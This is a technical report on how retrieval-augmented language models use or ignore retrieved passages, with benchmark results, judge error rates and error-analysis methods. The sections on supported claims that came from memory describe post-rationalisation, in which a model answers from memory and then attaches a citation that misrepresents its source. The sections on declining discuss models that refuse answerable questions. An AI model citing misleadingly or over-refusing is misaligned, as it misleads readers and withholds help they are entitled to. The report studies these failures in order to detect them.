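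The methods that helped with irrelevant passages usually made the model follow relevant ones less. Separate checks raised the score for irrelevant Wikipedia passages from 31.0 to 73.3 but lowered the score for gold passages by 10 points. On the two realistic datasets, the methods gained almost nothing when averaged over models and types of context. Someone building a system whose search often returns irrelevant passages might still accept worse results on relevant ones, but someone with a small, clean archive would not.

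Synthetic data made several methods look much better than they were. Suppressing memory heads, for example, raised the conflicting score from 25.9 to 84.0 on CounterFact but left it almost unchanged on Natural Questions. One cause of this difference was that the starting prompt gave instructions or examples for the other datasets but not for CounterFact. A prompt selected from 12 candidates raised GPT-4.1's conflicting score on CounterFact from 25.7 to 95.6, but GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with it on Natural Questions. A more complicated method should therefore have to beat a good prompt before a builder adopts it.

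Some of the "irrelevant" Wikipedia passages may help. For 14% of them, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. The DRUID scores for irrelevant contexts are even less reliable, because only about 17 of its 4,302 test items (0.4%) are of that type.

### Evidence from the real web

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) introduced DRUID in an earlier study, *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources and up to five pieces of evidence for each claim, one from the fact-checking article and the others from Google and Bing searches. Two people labelled each of the 5,490 claim-evidence pairs for relevance and for whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

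About half of the evidence from the searches was insufficient or took no clear position. Tests built from synthetic passages leave out such evidence, because every passage in them supports some answer.

Conflicts with memory were also less common than in synthetic data. When evidence supported a claim, it contradicted Llama-3.1-8B's own judgement 58.1% of the time, compared with 97.4% in CounterFact. The researchers call conflicts rare in retrieved text, but 58.1% is more than half. Evidence about claims that attract fact-checkers may also conflict with a model's memory more often than evidence about ordinary questions does, so the figure doesn't predict how often a company's documents will contradict its model.

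The researchers measured how far evidence moves a model by comparing the probabilities of three replies ("True", "False" and "None") before and after the model read it. They divided each rise by the largest rise possible, and each fall by the largest fall possible. For example, if some evidence refutes a claim and the probability of "False" rises from 0.30 to 0.65, it has risen by 0.35 out of a possible 0.70, which scores 0.5. If "True" falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and "None" from 0.10 to 0.05, each has fallen by half the possible amount and also scores 0.5. All three moved the right way, so the overall score is their average, 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

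Negative scores were common when synthetic evidence refuted a claim but rare with real evidence. This is reassuring for builders who worry that models will stick to their memory despite contrary evidence, although the study tested only Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B. The length of real evidence, its readability and its similarity to the claim each had little connection with how far the models used it. The models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such pages address the claim directly.

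Because so much evidence is inconclusive, a system often needs to recognise that it can't answer. The conflicting items that Hagström and colleagues took from DRUID for *CUB* often require the reply "None". Fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on these items from 57.1 to 13.2, while raising its score on gold contexts from 87.8 to 96.4. Suppressing the context heads raised the score on conflicting items to 81.4 but cut the score on gold contexts to 3.1. With those heads suppressed, the model had probably begun to answer "None" to almost everything, yet it would have ranked first on a test made up only of inconclusive evidence.

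## Assembling and checking a system that answers from documents

None of the methods compared in *CUB* helped with every kind of passage, so a builder needs several safeguards, each aimed at a different failure. They appear below in the order they apply to a question, from the rules the builder sets in advance to the point where the system declines to answer or asks a person.

### Deciding which source to follow

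The builder first decides, for each kind of document, what the system should do when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. The prompt can then state that rule, and testers can mark replies against it. Stating the rule in the prompt is the strongest influence on most models. With a bad rule, the system repeats false values without comment or rejects real updates, so the test set needs some documents with false values and some with real updates.

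The chosen model also has to be able to follow the rule. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced figures in retrieved passages with false ones and asked the questions again. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the passage's figure, added the one the model had learned in training, and disputed the source. The four smaller Qwen2.5 models produced only one such answer in total.

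Users can introduce errors too, for example by asking why the emperor lost at White Mountain when he won. Perez put a false premise in each test conversation, supplied a sheet of figures that refuted it, and ran every case ten times because replies vary. Across 16 model configurations, resistance to the premise depended more on a model's family and generation than on its size. Resistance was also partly independent of how well the model read the sheet, so a builder should test the two separately.

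### Checking that the search found enough

Before the model answers, a second model can judge whether the passages contain enough information, because the answering model often answers even when they don't. If the passages are insufficient, the system can search again with a different query. The error to check for is a fluent answer that cites a page where the answer doesn't appear.

The builder then chooses how many passages to supply, weighing retrieval recall against how reliably the model uses what it is given, and tests their order with the finished prompt. If accuracy drops when the gold document moves or when more passages are added, the order or the number of passages is wrong. The builder also needs to test any worked examples in the prompt. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, supplying ten passages instead of one did not significantly change how often Qwen2.5-7B kept its remembered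 figure, but adding four worked examples to a prompt that had none raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%.

All of this should happen before the model starts to reason. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (October 2026), Li, Shi and Li gave Qwen3-8B questions that require facts from several passages. It answered 35.0% correctly when distractors were present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed after it had reasoned but before it answered, and 47.0% when they were removed before it reasoned.

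### When earlier reasoning conflicts with the evidence

The same study tested what happens when the evidence changes after the model has reasoned, as it can when a system fetches better documents halfway through. The researchers made two versions of the supporting passages, one with the original answer and one with a false answer, such as a different birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. The model reasoned from one version, then had to answer with that reasoning still in its context but the passages replaced by the other version.

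They compared two ways of asking for the answer. In the first, the model continued from its old reasoning and answered at once. In the second, a new request supplied the question, the old reasoning and then the current passages, with further reasoning switched off. The table shows how often the answer followed the current passages on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

| Model | HotpotQA, continued | HotpotQA, new request | MuSiQue, continued | MuSiQue, new request |
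|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

When the models continued their old reasoning, they mostly repeated its outdated conclusion. They did much better with a new request, largely because it put the passages last. Putting the old reasoning after the passages lowered Gemma's HotpotQA score by 36.4 points and Qwen's by 31.3. It lowered gpt-oss's by only 7.2, so something else in the request mattered more for that model.

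Telling Qwen3-14B to check its reasoning against the evidence did not help. It followed the current passages 12.9% of the time with the instruction and 14.1% without it. Having the model reason again, with the old reasoning presented as notes that might be wrong, raised the figure to 86.6% and roughly doubled the amount of text it wrote.

Li and colleagues kept only cases in which the old reasoning had a clearly stated conclusion, and they created the conflicts by editing passages. Documents that are updated naturally may therefore cause less trouble. Even so, it is easy to have the system start the reasoning again when new evidence arrives, or at least put the new evidence after the old notes, and it should do so.

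### Asking for quotations and citations

Citations show a reader where to look. If the system also quotes its sources, a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the passage, which takes no judgement. Some models also gave better answers when they copied out the evidence first. However, models often misquote, and an accurate quotation may have little to do with the claim.

A citation can also be attached to the wrong part of an answer. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, the question was how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The reply cited documents for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but not for "three months", the only fact the reader wanted. A score averaged over only the citations present would still look good. A builder should therefore count the claims that need a citation and lack one, as well as the citations that fail.

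### Splitting an answer into claims

A sentence often contains several claims, and only one of them may be wrong. Suppose the library's system has these two passages:

- Passage 2: "The emperor's army defeated the Bohemian rebels near Prague on 8 November 1620."
- Passage 4: "In June 1621, 27 leaders of the revolt went to the scaffold."

The system replies: "The emperor's army won near Prague in 1620, after about an hour of fighting [2]. Twenty-seven rebel leaders died on the scaffold the following year [4]." A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, and a judge compares each claim with the passage cited for it.

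| Claim | Cited passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The emperor's army won the Battle of White Mountain | 2 | Supported |
| The battle took place near Prague | 2 | Supported |
| The battle took place in 1620 | 2 | Supported |
| The fighting lasted about an hour | 2 | Not in the passage |
| Twenty-seven leaders of the revolt died on the scaffold in 1621 | 4 | Supported |

Judging the first sentence as a whole would mean either rejecting three supported claims or accepting an unsupported one. Splitting it into claims can also introduce errors. If the splitter replaces "the following year" with a year other than 1621, the judge will test a claim that the answer never made. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of the split claims against the original answers.

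When the cited passage doesn't support a claim, the claim should be compared with each of the other passages. If one of them supports it, the answer needs a new citation. If none does, the claim has to be removed or the system has to search again. A contradiction is more serious than a missing detail and should get a separate verdict.

Figures are easiest to check when the model hasn't calculated them. Perez computed every total and ratio in code and gave the model the finished numbers, so each figure in a reply could be compared with a known value. For builders who don't want to write a checker, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes an answer, a list of facts and a citation threshold.

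Scores for claims and scores for whole answers are easy to confuse. If each claim has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is fully supported only 74% of the time.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

The language models used as judges make many mistakes. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Google's test of whether long replies stay within a supplied document, uses such judges. For the second version, the maintainers compared candidate judges' ratings of 320 replies with human ratings. The counts below follow from the rates in *The FACTS Leaderboard* for the two judges they chose.

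| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded replies wrongly rejected, of 252 | 42 | 69 |
| Ungrounded replies missed, of 68 | 35 | 22 |
| Verdicts that matched the human rating | 75.9% | 71.6% |

The maintainers had good reason not to choose judges by raw agreement with human ratings, since a judge that passed every reply would have agreed 78.8% of the time and caught no ungrounded replies. But Gemini missed about half of the ungrounded replies, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones. Both were judging long replies, which fail if they contain even one ungrounded claim. Judging a single short claim against one passage should be easier, though the small judge that Wan and colleagues used for summary sentences also did poorly on several collections.

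Such error rates matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are ungrounded and the judge performs as GPT-5 did. It would catch about 34 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 260 grounded replies, so fewer than one in eight of its flags would be correct.

The judge can still help to estimate how often the system fails. If it flags a share f of replies, catches a share s of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share a of the good ones, the true failure rate is

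(f − a) / (s − a)

With GPT-5's figures (s = 0.676, a = 0.274), flagging 30% of replies implies a failure rate of 6.5%, and flagging 33% implies 14%. A small error in s or a therefore changes the estimate a lot. A builder needs people to label several hundred of the system's own replies, including many bad ones, before relying on a judge.

### Published scores for grounding

In the maintainers' December 2025 results for the second version of FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. All of these models now have successors, but their order is a reason not to assume that a newer model stays closer to its documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test, although it had the best average over the four tests in the suite.

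The scores depend heavily on the judges, so differences of a few points between the leading models mean little. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version, with 1,719 examples, the top score was 83.6%. The second version uses the same prompts but has different judges and judging instructions. If the error rates above applied equally to every model, a model whose replies were all grounded would score only about 78%, and one whose replies were all ungrounded would score about 42%. But o4-mini scored 29.3%, so evidently either the error rates differ between models or disqualified replies lower some totals.

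Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting invented content, runs a similar comparison for summaries. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, using only the article's text. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard reports refusals separately because declining difficult articles could otherwise improve a model's results.

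When Vectara introduced this set of articles, soon after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles. A small, cheap model may therefore be the better choice for plain summaries, though the ranking relies on one automatic detector. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's own researchers acknowledge limitations in current detectors and propose a judge that is given examples of errors people have marked.

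Both tests give the model the right text and instruct it to use nothing else, so they don't measure how well it searches, chooses between conflicting documents or avoids being misled by a false one. FACTS Grounding also avoids requests that need mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge. Vectara's hallucination rate doesn't count omissions. The scores can help a builder shortlist models, but the final choice should depend on a test with the builder's own documents.

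### Supported claims that came from memory

A claim can pass every check above even if the model took it from memory and then looked for a matching passage. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*.

In the original test with planted words, Command R+, a model built for cited answers, cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when the model had marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it. These figures cover only the 63% to 70% of new answers that repeated the original statement.

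In the later version, Khan and Bhuyan found much lower rates with a smaller model, and showed why such tests need a run without the planted words. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited those passages somewhere, compared with all of the answers when no words were planted.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. With the same five passages, the agents' citations moved as often as the original model's or slightly more. The experiment could have detected a change of about 7 points. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't seem to make citations much more honest, and developers who want more honest citations have to reward them directly.

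Altering the evidence is a more direct test. Abbas and colleagues replaced a claim's figure throughout the passages and classed the claim as coming from memory if the model still gave the old figure. The rate was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

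The size of the change affects these rates. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own date instead of the passage's 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. Some of these replies probably show the model rejecting an implausible date, and it might have relied on the unaltered passage. The test therefore can't measure exactly how many claims come from memory in normal use.

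The researchers then tried to detect the claims from memory with a standard program that checks whether a passage supports a statement. It did no better than chance, because it didn't detect that the number in the claim differed from the one in the passage. The researchers instead attribute the result to post-rationalisation, in which the model chooses a citation to match its answer, so the citation naturally supports it. That is a good explanation for ordinary passages, but it can't apply here because they had removed the old figure from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing their figure, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so builders should run one alongside any language-model judge.

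Removing passages is less informative than altering them. Abbas and colleagues removed one passage at a time and measured how much less probable a claim became. When they used this measure to rank claims, it placed a claim from memory above one from the passages 54% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When one passage is missing, the model may still get the same fact from another passage or from memory, so a small drop in probability doesn't show where the claim came from.

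A reader who opens the cited passage and finds the claim there may not care whether the model took it from the passage or from memory. The difference matters more to a builder whose system will answer from files the model has never seen. A builder who alters documents to test this has to change the titles too. Abbas and colleagues did not change them at first, so a passage about 2029 could still be headed "2016 Summer Olympics", and this roughly doubled the measured rates.

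### Declining, or passing the question to a person

When a check fails, the system can search again, remove the doubtful claim, decline to answer, or send the question to a person. Searching again makes sense if the passages didn't contain enough information. Removing a claim works if the rest of the answer is still useful.

Whether to involve a person depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a needless review costs 1 unit and a bad answer that gets through costs c. If a share p of the flagged answers are really bad, reviewing them saves pc and wastes 1 − p, so it pays when

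p > 1/(1 + c)

If acting on a wrong flag does as much harm as acting on a right one does good, more than half of the flags must be right. At most 45% of the flags from Abbas and colleagues' best detector of claims from memory were right, so acting on them would have done more harm than good. In the earlier example with 34 correct flags and 260 wrong ones, reviewing flagged answers is worthwhile only if preventing a bad answer matters nearly eight times as much as avoiding a review. That may well be true for a drug dose, but probably not for a museum's opening hours.

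Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer on their own. Khan and Bhuyan's four models shared a base model, a prompt and a set of passages, yet the share of questions they declined ranged from 15% to 52%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports a similar trade-off in its test of web search. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of questions correctly, declined 4.4% and got 11.8% wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 73.2% correctly, declined 16.9% and got 9.9% wrong. Per hundred questions, Claude gave 1.9 fewer wrong answers than Gemini but also 10.6 fewer right ones, so its caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right one does good.

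A threshold for answering that is too strict is harder to notice than one that is too loose, because users complain about wrong answers but may just stop asking after refusals. A builder should therefore have someone read a sample of the refusals and count the questions that the system could have answered from the documents.

### An error analysis of 1,000 questions

Once the system is running, the builder can use its logs to find which step needs work. For each question, the log should hold the passages, the model's reply and its closed-book answer. The builder can collect the closed-book answer afterwards by asking the model the same question without the passages. A reviewer first checks whether the passages contain the right answer.

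If the answer is missing from the passages and the model declined to reply, the search failed. If it is missing and the model replied anyway, the reviewer checks whether the reply came from one of the passages. If the passages contain the answer but the model got it wrong, the reviewer compares the reply with the other passages and with the closed-book answer, which the model gives without any documents. Some replies, such as those that misread a table, will fit none of the categories below and need their own.

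The counts here are invented. Each system received 1,000 questions, all of which its archive could answer.

| Result | System A | System B | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the answer in the passages | 780 | 770 | Nothing |
| Answer not retrieved, and the model declined | 110 | 20 | How the text is cut up, the search queries, the number of passages |
| Retrieved but unused: the model replied that it was missing | 30 | 60 | Fewer distractors, a better order, copying out the evidence first |
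| Overridden by memory | 10 | 20 | The instruction about which source to follow |
| Copied from a wrong document | 25 | 70 | Outdated files, missing dates, the ranking of results |
| Answered without evidence | 45 | 60 | The check for sufficient text, the claim check, permission to decline |

If 20 of A's and 30 of B's answers given without evidence happened to be right, both systems have an accuracy of 80%. But A gave 60 wrong answers and declined 140 questions, while B gave 120 wrong answers and declined 80, so a user of B is twice as likely to be misled.

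The two systems also need different improvements. The passages lacked the answer for 155 of A's questions and 80 of B's, whether the model declined or answered without evidence. If a better search supplied the answer for half of these and the model got nine in ten of those right, accuracy would rise by about 6 points in A but only 2 in B. B would gain more from removing outdated files, which might prevent up to 70 errors.

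Fixing one kind of error can add to another. A stronger instruction to follow the documents could correct at most 20 of B's errors, the ones where it answered from memory instead, and it might add to the 70 that B copied from wrong documents. The smallest counts are also uncertain. With 10 cases in 1,000, the true rate could be from about 5 to 18 per thousand, so A and B may not differ in how often memory overrides the text.

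Accuracy can even fall when a system improves. Suppose B declined all 60 questions that it now answers without evidence. Its wrong answers would fall from 120 to 90, but its accuracy would drop from 80% to 77%, because 30 of those 60 answers were right. A team that tracked only accuracy would probably undo the change.
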